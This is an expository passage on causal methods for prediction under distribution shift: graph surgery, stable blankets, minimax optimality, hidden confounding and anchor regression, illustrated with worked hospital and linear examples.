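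p(y | x_S, do(x_M)) ∝ p(y | pa(y)) × ∏ p(x_i | pa(x_i)),

where the product now runs over the stable children of Y alone. A mutable variable can therefore affect the prediction in two ways. It may be a direct cause of Y, or it may be another cause of one of Y's stable effects, as aspirin is another cause of chest pain (or rather of its absence).

The same cancellation works for the plain regression, except that the mechanisms of Y's mutable children remain. Those mechanisms are the only difference between the two predictors, so the predictors are the same if Y has no mutable children. Zheng and colleagues prove that intervening on only Y's mutable children gives the same function as intervening on all the mutable variables.

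We can also interpret f_S without the do-operator. Multiplying p(x_S, y | do(x_M)) by any distribution p*(x_M) that does not depend on the other variables gives the joint distribution of an environment, P*, in which the mutable variables take their values at random, as treatments do in a randomised trial. The extra factor does not involve y, so it cancels as well, and in P* f_S is the ordinary conditional mean of Y given all the covariates. This is why f_S and the plain regression are the same function at hospital B, where the test result is noise. Zheng and colleagues also estimate f_S by generating artificial data that follow P* and fitting an ordinary regression to them.

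### A linear example

The simulation by Zheng and colleagues, in which the effect of the target on a covariate ranges from −2 to 4, is simple enough to solve exactly. The equations are

X_3 = 5 + N_3

Y = 0.5X_3 + N_Y

X_1 = αY + N_1

X_2 = Y − X_1 + X_3 + N_2.

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. N_3 has variance 1, N_Y has variance 0.25, and N_1 and N_2 each have variance 0.01. The number α is 1 in training, so X_1 is the mutable variable. X_2 and X_3 are stable. X_2 is an effect of both Y and X_1.

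Deleting the mechanism of X_1 leaves p(x_3) × p(y | x_3) × p(x_2 | y, x_1, x_3), and p(x_3) cancels. The remaining factors amount to two independent estimates of Y. One is 0.5X_3, whose error is N_Y. The other comes from rearranging the last equation:

X_1 + X_2 − X_3 = Y + N_2.

The best combination of two independent Gaussian estimates weights each by the other's error variance, so

f_S = [0.01 × 0.5X_3 + 0.25 × (X_1 + X_2 − X_3)] / 0.26.

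(The paper's own formula has X_3 in place of 0.5X_3, a slip that would make predictions too high by about 0.1 on average.)

To find the risk in an environment with some other α, substitute the equations for the data. Whatever α is, X_1 + X_2 − X_3 equals Y + N_2, because X_1 enters X_2 with a minus sign and the two cancel. The error is then

Y − f_S = [0.26Y − 0.01 × 0.5X_3 − 0.25(Y + N_2)] / 0.26

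= [0.01(Y − 0.5X_3) − 0.25N_2] / 0.26

= (0.01N_Y − 0.25N_2) / 0.26.

The last line does not contain α, so the risk is (0.0001 × 0.25 + 0.0625 × 0.01)/0.0676, or about 0.0096, in every environment. The calculation does not use the equation for X_1, so the risk would be the same if X_1 depended nonlinearly on Y or also depended on X_3.

The plain regression has a third estimate of Y available. In training, X_1 equals Y + N_1, which is as precise as X_1 + X_2 − X_3. Weighting each estimate by the reciprocal of its error variance (4, 100 and 100) gives

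[4 × 0.5X_3 + 100X_1 + 100(X_1 + X_2 − X_3)] / 204,

with a training risk of 1/204, or about 0.0049. But in an environment with a different α, X_1 is αY + N_1, and the error becomes

[4N_Y + 100(1 − α)Y − 100N_1 − 100N_2] / 204.

The term in Y does not cancel unless α = 1. Since Y has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5, its mean square is 6.75, and the risk works out as

[204 + 200(1 − α) + 67,500(1 − α)²] / 41,616.

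| α | Plain regression | Regression on X_3 alone | f_S | Lowest possible risk there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 14.6 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 0.0020 |
| 0 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 0.0054 |
| 1 (training) | 0.0049 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 0.0049 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 0.0006 |

At the training value of α, the plain regression has half the risk of f_S, but its risk is lower only when α is between about 0.95 and 1.055. At α = −2, its risk is 29 times that of predicting 2.5 for every case.

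Both predictors rely on X_1 to nearly the same extent, which may be surprising. Written out with their coefficients, they are

f_S = 0.96X_1 + 0.96X_2 − 0.94X_3

plain regression = 0.98X_1 + 0.49X_2 − 0.48X_3.

f_S gives X_1 and X_2 equal weight, which matters because X_2 contains X_1 with a minus sign. Adding the two therefore cancels X_1's contribution and leaves Y. The plain regression leaves about half of X_1 uncancelled and uses it as direct evidence about Y.

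### Compared with predicting from direct causes only

A more cautious approach is to predict Y only from its direct causes, here with 0.5X_3. Its risk is also the same in every environment. Kühne and colleagues note that this holds whenever Y is a function of its causes plus independent noise, since the error is then just the noise. If the amount of noise depends on the causes, the risk can change with their distribution, but the regression on the causes is still the right function.

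A predictor that uses only causes is also harder to game. In the insurance example of Kühne and colleagues, if the insurer's model uses only causes of claims, such as missing safety features, a driver cannot lower the premium by choosing another colour of car and has to reduce the risk of a claim instead.

This makes predictions less accurate. In the linear example, predicting from X_3 alone has a risk of 0.25, which is 26 times the risk of f_S. Almost all the information about Y that holds in every environment is in the mechanism of X_2, an effect of Y.

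Adding X_2 to the regression does not recover this information. Substituting the equation for X_1 gives

X_2 − X_3 = (1 − α)Y − N_1 + N_2.

In training, where α = 1, the right-hand side is pure noise, so a regression on X_2 and X_3 would give X_2 no weight. At α = −2, the right-hand side is three times Y plus a little noise. X_2 is informative about Y only when we know X_1, and any regression that includes X_1 depends on the training value of α. The only subsets of covariates that give the same regression in every environment are {X_3} and the empty set.

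In this example, f_S is also hard to game through X_1. Raising X_1 by one unit lowers X_2 by one unit, which leaves the prediction unchanged. This protection depends on X_2 responding as the model describes. If someone could change the recorded value of X_1 after X_2 was measured, the prediction would change.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a linear version of the aspirin example. The coefficient for smoking's effect on aspirin use differed between environments, ranging from −100 to 100 in the test environments. They trained the surgery estimator on 1,000 cases from a single environment, which is enough in principle because the mechanisms it uses are the same everywhere. They trained the competing methods on 10,000 cases from ten environments. Plain regression did better than surgery in test environments close to the training ones and much worse in those far from them, as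 in the table above.

The other competitor was an existing method that searches the training data for a subset of covariates with a stable regression. The right choice was the empty set, but in 70% of 500 repetitions the method chose every covariate, which made it plain regression. It failed more because stability is hard to test for than because subset regression is flawed. Graph surgery doesn't need this test because the researchers supply the graph, which was correct in this simulation. If the graph were wrong, the proof of invariance would not apply.

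Hidden variables can also make f_S impossible to calculate. In the aspirin example, the data determine p(y) and p(c | y, a) even though nobody recorded smoking. In other graphs, two causal models can match in everything observable and still give different values for E[Y | x_S, do(x_M)].

### Invariance does not imply minimax optimality

The proof that f_S is the same in every environment does not establish how well it predicts. Many useless predictors, including any constant, are also the same in every environment.

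A less trivial case comes from an extension of graph surgery, in which Subbaswamy and colleagues also delete the target's own mechanism if it may change. In the aspirin example this leaves p(c | y, a), which they normalise over y. With the invented numbers, a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain gets a cancer probability of 0.4/0.45, or 89%. This figure is the same at every hospital, but it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer, so it is much too high for a hospital where the rate is 10%.

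For any subset S′ of the stable variables, E[Y | x_{S′}, do(x_M)] is also the same in every environment, because summing the other stable variables out of an expression that doesn't depend on e gives a result that doesn't depend on e. Liu and colleagues call these functions the stable predictors. Their invariance does not determine which of them has the lowest worst-case risk, or whether some other predictor does better.

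In the linear example, f_S is minimax optimal among all predictors because it is the best predictor at α = 0, where X_1 is pure noise, and its risk is no higher at any other α. Invariance does not guarantee this bound on the risk at other α.

Kühne and colleagues give an example where it fails. Let Y be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. An instrument gives a reading V of 0 or 1, and W is 1 if somebody switched the instrument on and 0 if not. When the instrument is off, V is a coin flip. When it is on, V is 0 if Y is −1 and 1 otherwise. W is the mutable variable, and whether somebody switches the instrument on can depend on Y.

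Here f_S = E[Y | v, do(w)] takes three values. If the instrument is off, the reading carries no information about Y, so f_S is 0, the overall mean. If it is on and reads 0, Y must be −1, so f_S is −1. If it is on and reads 1, and the decision to switch it on was independent of Y, then Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so f_S is 1/2.

| When the instrument is on | Risk of f_S | Risk of always predicting 0 |
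| --- | --- | --- |
| In 3/4 of cases where Y is −1 or 1, and 1/4 of cases where Y is 0 (training) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Only when Y is 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Never | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second environment, f_S is wrong in every case. When Y is 0, the instrument is on and reads 1, so f_S predicts 1/2. When Y is −1 or 1, the instrument is off, so f_S predicts 0. The risk is (1/4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 3/4. No other way of switching the instrument on gives a higher risk, because the squared error of f_S is at most 1 when Y is −1 or 1 and at most 1/4 when Y is 0. Its worst-case risk over the family is therefore 3/4, compared with 2/3 for always predicting 0.

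Y has no causes in this model, so a predictor that uses only direct causes always predicts 0. This predictor is also stable, but it ignores the reading. The stable predictor that uses more information therefore has the higher worst-case risk, even though neither function changes between environments.

Error in the training environment does not reveal the problem. Subbaswamy and colleagues choose between stable predictors by their error on held-out data from the training environments. Kühne and colleagues point out that this rule would select f_S here, because its training risk is 0.25, compared with 0.67 for the other predictor.

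## When is an ordinary regression on selected variables already the best worst-case predictor?

In the instrument example, f_S has a higher worst-case risk than a constant, which is possible because of the shape of the causal graph. For many other graphs, f_S is the ordinary regression of Y on some of the covariates, and no predictor has a lower worst-case risk if the family contains strong enough interventions.

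### The graph condition

The covariates fall into three groups. X_C contains the mutable children of Y, the mutable variables that Y affects directly. X_D contains all other descendants of those children, and X_A contains the rest. Liu and colleagues' graph condition is that Y has no direct arrow into X_D.

They illustrate the condition with two small graphs. Both contain the chain Y → X_M → X_1, where X_M is mutable and X_1 is stable, so X_D consists of X_1 alone. The first graph also has a stable variable X_2, which X_M does not affect, and it meets the condition because it has no arrow from Y to X_1. The second graph has only the three variables of the chain, plus an arrow from Y to X_1, which violates the condition. The instrument example has this graph.

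The hospital example can be extended so that the condition either holds or fails. Suppose staff give each patient an amount of fluid F, following the same protocol at every hospital. The test result T is a mutable child of Y, and F is a descendant of T. If the protocol uses only the test result, so that F = T + N_F, where N_F is independent noise with variance 1, the condition holds. If staff also examine the patient, so that F = T + Y + N_F, there is an arrow from Y to F and the condition fails.

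Liu and colleagues check the condition from data. They learn which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, use differences between environments to find X_C and X_D, and look for a link between Y and X_D. Any such link must point away from Y, because X_D contains only descendants of Y. The check assumes faithfulness, and it requires every mutable mechanism to differ between at least two training environments. The condition failed in their Alzheimer's data because the learned graph has an arrow from the everyday-activities score, which stands for the disease, to the medial temporal lobe, a brain region downstream of a mutable child.

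### Removing the do-operator

When the condition holds, f_S(x) = E[Y | x_A], the regression of Y on all covariates except its mutable children and their descendants. The proof by Liu and colleagues starts from the product formula for f_S.

As Zheng and colleagues also prove, only the mutable children of Y need the do-operator. The mechanisms of the other mutable variables do not involve y, so we can leave them in the formula:

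p(y | x_S, do(x_M)) = p(y | x_A, x_D, do(x_C)).

Written out, the right-hand side is proportional to

[p(y | pa(y)) × ∏_{i in A} p(x_i | pa(x_i))] × ∏_{j in D} p(x_j | pa(x_j)).

No variable in the square brackets has a parent in X_C or X_D. A covariate with such a parent would descend from a mutable child, so it would not be in X_A. If Y had such a parent, the graph would contain a cycle. The bracketed expression is therefore the ordinary joint density p(y, x_A).

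Under the graph condition, the remaining factors do not involve y, so they cancel when we divide by the total over y. This leaves p(y, x_A)/p(x_A), which is p(y | x_A).

The same argument works in the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Each rule requires a d-separation in an altered graph. Rule 2, which replaces setting a variable with observing it, is applied first to the mutable variables that are not children of Y. Rule 1, which drops an observed variable, then removes X_D and leaves p(y | x_A, do(x_C)). Finally, rule 3, which drops the setting of a variable, removes do(x_C).

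To apply rule 3, we delete the arrows into those set variables that are not ancestors of any variable we condition on. If the conditioning variables then d-separate the set variables from Y, setting those variables does not change the distribution of Y given the conditioning variables. Since X_A contains no descendants of X_C, we delete every arrow into X_C, and X_A then d-separates X_C from Y. In the hospital example, changing a test result does not change the patient's severity or bacterial load.

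An arrow from Y into X_D breaks this argument. The variable it points to carries information about Y, so we cannot use rule 1 to drop it. Some mutable child of Y is an ancestor of that variable, so rule 3 no longer allows us to delete the arrow from Y into the child. While that arrow remains, no set of variables can d-separate Y from the child, so rule 3 does not apply. Rule 2 fails as well, because it deletes only the arrows out of the child and so keeps the arrow from Y.

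Liu and colleagues conclude that the do-operator reduces to a conditional distribution if and only if the graph condition holds. Their proof of the "only if" half uses faithfulness, which the proposition does not list as an assumption. When the condition fails and there are no hidden variables, the product formula still gives f_S, but f_S is no longer a regression on a subset of covariates.

In the first version of the fluid example, the factor p(f | t) does not involve severity, so it cancels and f_S is L. In the second version, p(f | t, y) remains and provides a second estimate of severity, F − T = Y + N_F, which is as precise as L. Averaging the two estimates gives f_S = (L + F − T)/2, which has a risk of 0.5 at every hospital. A regression on all three covariates gives this function only at hospital B, where the test result is noise.

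### The stable blanket

A regression on X_A may need only a few of the variables in X_A. Kühne and colleagues call X_C and X_D together the forbidden descendants of Y. The stable blanket, which Pfister and colleagues introduced in 2021, consists of the direct causes of Y, the children of Y that are not forbidden, and those children's other direct causes. The rest of X_A is independent of Y given the stable blanket, so regressing Y on the blanket gives the same function as regressing Y on X_A. The blanket can contain mutable variables because it includes all direct causes of Y, even mutable ones.

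The stable blanket is an invariant subset, which means that the distribution of Y given those covariates is the same in every environment. To see this, follow any path from the environment node to Y and look at the last variable before Y:

- A direct cause of Y is in the blanket and blocks the path.
- If the variable is a forbidden child, the path has a collider there or further downstream. Neither the collider nor its descendants are in the blanket, so the collider blocks the path.
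- An allowed child is in the blanket, and it blocks the path unless it is a collider. If it is one, the variable before it on the path is another direct cause of that child, which is also in the blanket and blocks the path.

The regression on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment among predictors that ignore the forbidden descendants (Lemma 2 of Kühne and colleagues). This is because X_A as a whole is also invariant, so the best function of X_A is the same in every environment and equals the regression on the blanket. The lemma requires neither the graph condition nor strong interventions. It also implies that regressing on the stable blanket is never worse than regressing on the direct causes alone. Under faithfulness, no invariant subset contains a forbidden descendant, so the stable blanket is the most predictive invariant subset.

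A linear model from the same paper shows how much the blanket can add. With independent noise of variance 1,

Y = X_1 + 0.8X_2 + 0.4N_Y

X_3 = 1.2Y + 0.5N_3

X_4 = 1.4Y + 0.55X_2 + 0.2N_4

X_5 = 1.3X_4 + 0.2N_5.

X_1 and X_4 are mutable. The forbidden descendants are X_4 and X_5, and the stable blanket is {X_1, X_2, X_3}. We can compute the risk of three regressions when an intervention adds a constant to X_4.

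| Constant added to X_4 | Direct causes | Stable blanket | All covariates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (training) | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.35 |

Using X_3 roughly halves the risk compared with the direct causes alone. The regression on all covariates has even lower risk when the added constant is below about 0.45. This does not contradict Lemma 2, which covers only predictors that ignore X_4 and X_5. To show that the stable blanket is minimax among all predictors, we need an assumption about how much X_4 can change.

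### A theorem whose family depends on the subset

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla et al., 2015) proves in Theorem 4 that, for an invariant subset X_U, E[Y | x_U] has the lowest worst-case squared loss of all predictors over a family Q_U. This family contains every joint distribution that satisfies a technical condition on densities and in which Y given X_U has the same distribution as in training.

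Kühne and colleagues prove a version for a wider set of losses. For any distribution in Q_U, there is another in Q_U with the same joint distribution of X_U and Y, but with the other covariates independent of the pair (X_U, Y). Under this second distribution, the other covariates don't help predict Y, so no predictor has lower risk than the regression on X_U. The regression has the same risk under both distributions, so every predictor's worst-case risk is at least as high as the regression's.

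The original hospital example illustrates the objection that Q_U changes with the subset. Severity has the same overall distribution in every hospital, so the empty subset is invariant. By Theorem 4, always predicting 0 is minimax over the corresponding family, with a worst-case risk of 2. The subset {L} is also invariant, and predicting L is minimax over its own family, with a worst-case risk of 1. But the family for the empty subset includes hospitals where bacterial load is unrelated to severity, which the causal model rules out. Over the hospitals the model allows, predicting L is better than predicting 0.

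Liu and colleagues nevertheless rely on Theorem 4. They show that f_S is an ordinary conditional mean, then cite the theorem to conclude that f_S has the lowest worst-case risk among the stable predictors. This argument has a gap because the scrambled distribution may lie outside the causal family. For example, if the fluid protocol also depends on bacterial load, so that F = T + L + N_F, the graph condition holds and f_S is L. Scrambling would make T and F jointly independent of L, but no ordering policy can produce that distribution because F − T always equals L + N_F.

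The conclusion still holds in this example. When the test result is noise, T and F depend on the load, but they add no information about severity once the load is known. This weaker property is enough to prove the conclusion.

### When interventions are strong enough

Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues states that the regression on the stable blanket is minimax among all measurable predictors if every environment e has a partner e′ in the family such that the stable blanket has the same distribution in both, and the forbidden descendants are independent of Y given the other covariates in e′. The manipulated children and everything downstream of them then add no information about Y in e′, so the regression on the stable blanket is the best predictor there. It also has the same risk in e′ as in e, as the partner argument described earlier requires.

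The second version of the assumption is easier to check. For each environment in the family, it requires the family to include another that is identical except that independent noise replaces the mechanism of every mutable child. Hospital B is such an environment.

This version also requires the graph to satisfy their condition (6):

CH(Y) ∩ DE(CH_int(Y)) ⊆ CH_int(Y).

Here CH and DE stand for children and descendants, and CH_int(Y) is the set of mutable children, X_C. Any child of Y that descends from a mutable child must also be mutable. Equivalently, Y has no arrow into X_D, which is Liu and colleagues' condition in different notation.

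The proof needs the condition at the step where it replaces X_C with noise, which removes the arrows from Y into X_C. An arrow from Y into X_D would remain, because the mechanisms in X_D do not change, and X_D would still carry information about Y. Without such an arrow, X_A blocks every path from Y to the forbidden descendants. The theorem also fills the gap in the 2023 proof, because Liu and colleagues let the mutable mechanisms vary arbitrarily, which includes replacing them with noise.

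Kühne and colleagues suggest the assumption is plausible when the children of a health outcome are sensor readings or patient questionnaires that do not affect one another. It is less plausible when a measurement influences a treatment decision that also depends directly on the patient's condition, as in the second fluid protocol.

Interventions can be strong enough in the limit even if no single one removes all the information. Suppose hospitals differ in the precision of their laboratories instead of their ordering policies, so that T = Y + sN_T for some positive s. The best predictor at a given hospital has a risk of s²/(1 + s²), which is always below 1 but approaches 1 as s grows. If s has no upper limit, L is still minimax, by a version of the theorem that needs only a sequence of environments. If s is at most 3, the predictor (9L + T)/10 has a worst-case risk of 0.9, so L is no longer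 minimax even though the graph condition holds.

Training data may not show whether strong interventions are possible. In another example by Kühne and colleagues, Y has mean 0 and variance 1, X_1 = δ + Y + N_1 and X_2 = δ + N_2, where δ differs between environments and each noise term has variance 1. We can think of X_1 as a reading from an instrument whose calibration is off by δ, and X_2 as its reading for a blank sample. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor is always 0, with a risk of 1. The predictor (X_1 − X_2)/3 cancels the calibration error and has a risk of 2/3 in every training environment. But if the instrument fails and X_1 becomes independent noise, this predictor's risk rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9. Under Theorem 5, the constant is the better worst-case choice only if the family of environments includes such failures.

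New environments may also add arrows to the graph. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same if the graph still has no cycles and the new inputs to mutable mechanisms do not include Y or any forbidden descendant.

Suppose that severe infection causes fever and that a mutable prescription policy determines who gets a fever-reducing drug. The stable blanket then consists of the load, the fever and the drug. If a new hospital prescribes the drug based on the blood test, the drug and the fever become descendants of a mutable child. The stable blanket shrinks to the load, and the old regression is generally no longer invariant.

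### Hidden variables and cycles

These results assume that the data include every common cause and that the graph has no cycles. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the graphical definitions to models without these restrictions.

With hidden variables, the graph may not guarantee any invariant subset. Suppose a mutable variable X_1 causes Y, and a hidden variable affects both. If we leave X_1 out, changes in its mechanism affect Y through X_1. If we condition on X_1, we open a path from its mechanism to Y through the hidden variable.

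When the graph guarantees an invariant subset, Xiang finds one by looking for paths from the environment node to Y on which every intermediate variable is a collider. The method removes at least one suitable collider from each path, along with its descendants. It then takes the Markov blanket of Y among the remaining covariates, which is the smallest set that makes the others irrelevant to Y within a single environment. Xiang calls the result a stable frontier, and uses the name stable blanket only when every choice of colliders gives the same set.

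Kühne and colleagues give an example with two frontiers:

Y = N_Y

X_1 = aY + N_1

X_2 = δ + N_2

X_3 = X_2 + N_3.

Only δ changes between environments, and each noise term has variance 1. Because of hidden common causes, N_1 and N_2 have covariance 1/2, as do N_Y and N_3. The two frontiers are {X_1}, with risk 1/(1 + a²), and {X_2, X_3}, with risk 3/4. At a = 2, {X_1} is better because its risk is 0.2, but at a = 1/2 its risk is 0.8, so {X_2, X_3} is better. Choosing between them therefore requires the value of a, which the graph does not show.

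In this example, a function of X_1 and the difference X_3 − X_2 has a lower risk than the predictor from either frontier for any positive a. Its risk is 3/(3a² + 4) in every environment. A regression on all three covariates would not recover this function, because that regression changes with δ.

Kühne and colleagues extend Lemma 2 to each frontier, comparing it with predictors that use only the covariates kept in its construction. They also extend Theorem 5 for families with suitable partner environments, but leave open a version based on a graph condition.

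Cycles arise when variables affect each other, as price and supply do. Xiang treats each group of variables that all affect one another as a single unit. In models with cycles but no hidden variables, there is again a unique smallest set that is informative about Y and invariant. Models with both cycles and hidden variables need further conditions. Xiang's main results concern invariance, so they do not by themselves show that a regression on these sets is minimax.

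### Graphs that violate the condition

For every fully observed acyclic graph that violates the graph condition, Kühne and colleagues construct a model in which the stable blanket is not optimal. The model is linear with Gaussian noise, and its family of environments includes those in which noise replaces the mutable children. They take a stable child of Y that descends from a mutable child and subtract the contributions of its other direct causes. The remainder is a multiple of Y plus independent noise, and using it improves the prediction in every environment. In the second fluid protocol, the remainder is F − T, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.5 at every hospital.

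Every graph also admits a model in which the stable blanket is optimal. For instance, if Y is an exact function of its direct causes, the regression on the blanket has zero risk in every environment. The graph condition is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every model with a given graph, but when a graph violates it, the blanket may or may not be optimal in a particular model.

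## How does the answer change when shifts are limited or a common cause is hidden?

The stable blanket has been shown to be optimal when the data include every common cause and some environment makes the forbidden descendants useless. But hospitals may not record their patients' frailty, and the hospitals may differ from one another only moderately. The minimax predictor then often lies between the plain regression and the conditional interventional expectation.

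### A hidden cause and a limited shift

Suppose that frailty, H, raises both the bacterial load X and the severity Y, and that no hospital records it:

X = H + N + a

Y = X + H

H and N are independent standard normal variables. The shift a differs between hospitals, for instance because patients seek help earlier or later in an infection. It is independent of H and N, and its mean square E[a²] is at most C. In training, a is 0.

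Setting the load from outside does not change frailty H, which averages zero, so E[Y | do(X = x)] = x. In training, half of the variance of X comes from H, so the best guess for H at an observed load of x is x/2, and the plain regression predicts 1.5x.

The error of a predictor bX is (2 − b)H + (1 − b)N + (1 − b)a. Its worst-case risk is therefore

(2 − b)² + (1 + C)(1 − b)²,

which is smallest at b = (3 + C)/(2 + C). This slope is 1.5 at C = 0 and tends to 1, the effect of setting X, as C grows.

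| C | Minimax slope | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of slope 1.5 | Worst-case risk of slope 1.25 | Worst-case risk of slope 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (training) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The size of the admissible shifts determines whether the plain regression or the interventional predictor has the lower worst-case risk. At C = 2 the two are tied, and a slope halfway between them has a lower worst-case risk than either.

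No nonlinear predictor has lower worst-case risk. If a is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance C, then X and Y are jointly Gaussian and the conditional mean of Y has the minimax slope. That predictor's risk is highest when E[a²] = C, so this environment passes the test for minimax optimality. The minimax predictor is therefore the regression an analyst would learn from a hospital with the largest allowed shift.

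Limited shifts have the same effect when nothing is hidden. In the original hospital example, suppose that hospitals differ only in an additive shift s in the blood test, so that T = Y + N_T + s, where s is independent of everything else and E[s²] is at most C. The minimax predictor is then L + (T − L)/(2 + C), which moves from the plain regression (L + T)/2 towards L as C grows from 0. Its worst-case risk is (1 + C)/(2 + C), the same as in the frailty example. Christiansen and colleagues explain that the two problems match because we can rewrite a model that contains an effect of Y as one with a hidden common cause. Here the noise in severity corresponds to frailty, since it affects Y and, through Y, the test result.

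The answer also depends on which variable shifts. Suppose a stays at 0 and hospitals differ in how much frailty varies, with E[H²] at most V. The worst-case risk is V(2 − b)² + (1 − b)², and the minimax slope is 1 + V/(1 + V). This slope is 1.5 at the training value V = 1 and rises towards 2 as V grows, moving away from the effect of setting X. With slope 2 the error is −N, which does not involve frailty. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which the hidden cause is smoking or socioeconomic status. Protection against very strong shifts therefore leads to the causal effect only if the shifts act on the covariates and not on the hidden cause.

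### When the causal function is minimax

Christiansen and colleagues study models of the form Y = f(X) + ξ, where hidden variables may make the noise ξ depend on X. They call f the causal function. Interventions may change how X arises, but not f, ξ or the hidden variables.

If there are no interventions, the conditional mean is the best predictor. If at least one intervention in the family makes X independent of the hidden variables, the causal function f is minimax. This again follows from the test for minimax optimality. The error of f is ξ under every intervention, so its risk is always the same, and f is the conditional mean when X is independent of ξ.

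In the frailty example, a shift can remove the confounding only if it depends on H. If a = −H, the load becomes N, which is unrelated to frailty. This shift has a mean square of 1, so if shifts may depend on frailty, slope 1 is minimax once C reaches 1.

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore lose the guarantee even if the bound on the size of the shifts is correct. Suppose the analyst sets C = 2 and uses slope 1.25, expecting a risk of at most 0.75. At a hospital where frail patients come in early, the shift might be a = −√2 H. Its mean square is 2, as allowed, but the risk is 1.28.

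For linear predictors, the causal function is also the unique minimax solution when interventions make X vary without bound in every direction at once. The example approaches this case as C goes to infinity.

Even when f is not minimax, a predictor g whose worst-case risk is no higher than that of f cannot be very far from it. The mean squared difference between f and g is at most 4 Var(ξ) in every environment. This is because, in root mean square, f and g are each at most one standard deviation of ξ away from Y, so they are at most two standard deviations from each other. The bound can be loose, because it depends on all the noise in Y and not just the part that confounding creates. In the frailty example the bound is 4, while the mean squared difference between the minimax predictor and f is at most 1/(2 + C).

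Choosing g over f is risky if the true environment may lie outside the assumed family, where g can do worse than f. On any smaller family, the worst-case risk of g is still no higher than that of f, because the risk of f is the same in every environment. In the frailty example, the minimax slope for a limit C has a higher worst-case risk than the causal slope of 1 once the true limit exceeds 2C + 2. For an analyst who assumes C = 2, the causal slope becomes the better choice only when the true limit is above 6, three times the assumed one. For plain regression, which is the case C = 0, the threshold is 2.

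### What the training data have to reveal

The formula for the minimax slope uses the effect of X on Y, which the analyst cannot learn from a single hospital's data. In training, X has variance 2, Y has variance 5 and their covariance is 3. A model Y = βX + ξ fits these figures for any β, as long as the covariance of ξ and X is 3 − 2β. The minimax slope is then β + (3 − 2β)/(2 + C). At C = 2 this is 1.25 if β = 1, 1.5 if β = 1.5 and 1.75 if β = 2. Because all the variables are Gaussian, the analyst cannot tell these models apart with any amount of data from this hospital.

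Christiansen and colleagues use the term distribution generalization for the case where the training distribution determines a predictor that is minimax, or as close to minimax as we like. They prove that this holds within the training range of X if the data identify f and either at least one intervention removes the confounding or all of them preserve it. An intervention preserves the confounding if the hidden variables affect X through the same term as in training, as they do under an additive independent shift. Once we know f, we can calculate ξ = Y − f(X) for each patient and work out what would happen if a shift changed X while ξ stayed the same.

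Under other interventions, the training data may not determine the best predictor, even when f is known. Let H = σε, where ε has variance 1, and suppose that H enters the equations for X and Y only as H/σ. Then σ cancels out, so the training data carry no information about it. If an intervention sets X to iH for some positive number i, the best slope becomes β + 1/(iσ), which depends on σ. For any slope other than β, some value of σ makes the risk exceed the lowest possible risk by as much as we like.

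Differences between environments help identify f. If average load and average severity are both 2 units higher at a second hospital, and the shift does not affect frailty, then β must be 1. Econometricians call a variable used this way, here the hospital, an instrument.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses such differences to protect against shifts of limited size. It requires an anchor A, an observed variable that has no causes within the model, such as a hospital label. Let R = Y − b·X be the error of a linear predictor, with all variables centred. In the notation of Oberst and colleagues, the method minimises

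E[R²] + λ E[(E[R | A])²].

The second term measures the part of the error that the anchor predicts. If the anchor is a hospital label, the term takes the average error at each hospital, squares it, and averages the squares over hospitals. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data.

For a linear structural causal model, this objective equals the worst-case risk over all interventions that replace A with a variable ν, independent of the noise, such that

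E[νν^T] ⪯ (1 + λ) E[AA^T].

The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction the mean square of ν is at most 1 + λ times that of A in training. The proof uses the fact that, in a linear model, R is a multiple of A plus noise independent of A, so the mean square of R is the sum of a part due to A and a part due to the noise. Replacing A with ν changes only the part due to A, and multiplies it by at most 1 + λ.

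Suppose we pool equal numbers of patients from two hospitals with a = 1 and a = −1 in the frailty example. The average error at each hospital is (1 − b)a, and the objective is

(2 − b)² + (1 + 1 + λ)(1 − b)².

This is the earlier worst-case risk with C = 1 + λ. Pooled least squares (λ = 0) has slope 4/3 and is minimax for C = 1. The slope is 1.25 at λ = 1 and tends to 1 as λ grows. At λ = −1, the method ignores differences between hospitals and gives a slope of 1.5.

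The analyst doesn't need to know the causal graph or the value of β for this. The anchor may affect X, Y or the hidden variables, and the guarantee covers stronger shifts of the same type. But if the anchor affects Y directly or through a hidden cause, the limit as λ grows need not equal the causal effect.

### Shifts in variance

Hospitals with the same average load can differ in how much their load varies. Suppose that a is 0 at one hospital and has mean 0 and variance 1 at another. The average error is then zero at both hospitals for every slope, so the anchor penalty is also zero. With equal numbers of patients, anchor regression returns the pooled slope of 1.4 for any λ.

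Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed a method that can use this difference, and a journal published a later version in 2026. They call it Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). It compares risks instead of average errors. One environment, labelled 0, serves as a reference, and the method minimises

R_0(b) + γ ∑_e ω_e [R_e(b) − R_0(b)],

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is least squares in the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. For the two hospitals, R_1(b) − R_0(b) = (1 − b)², so with equal weights the objective is the worst-case risk for C = γ/2. Setting γ = 4 gives slope 1.25.

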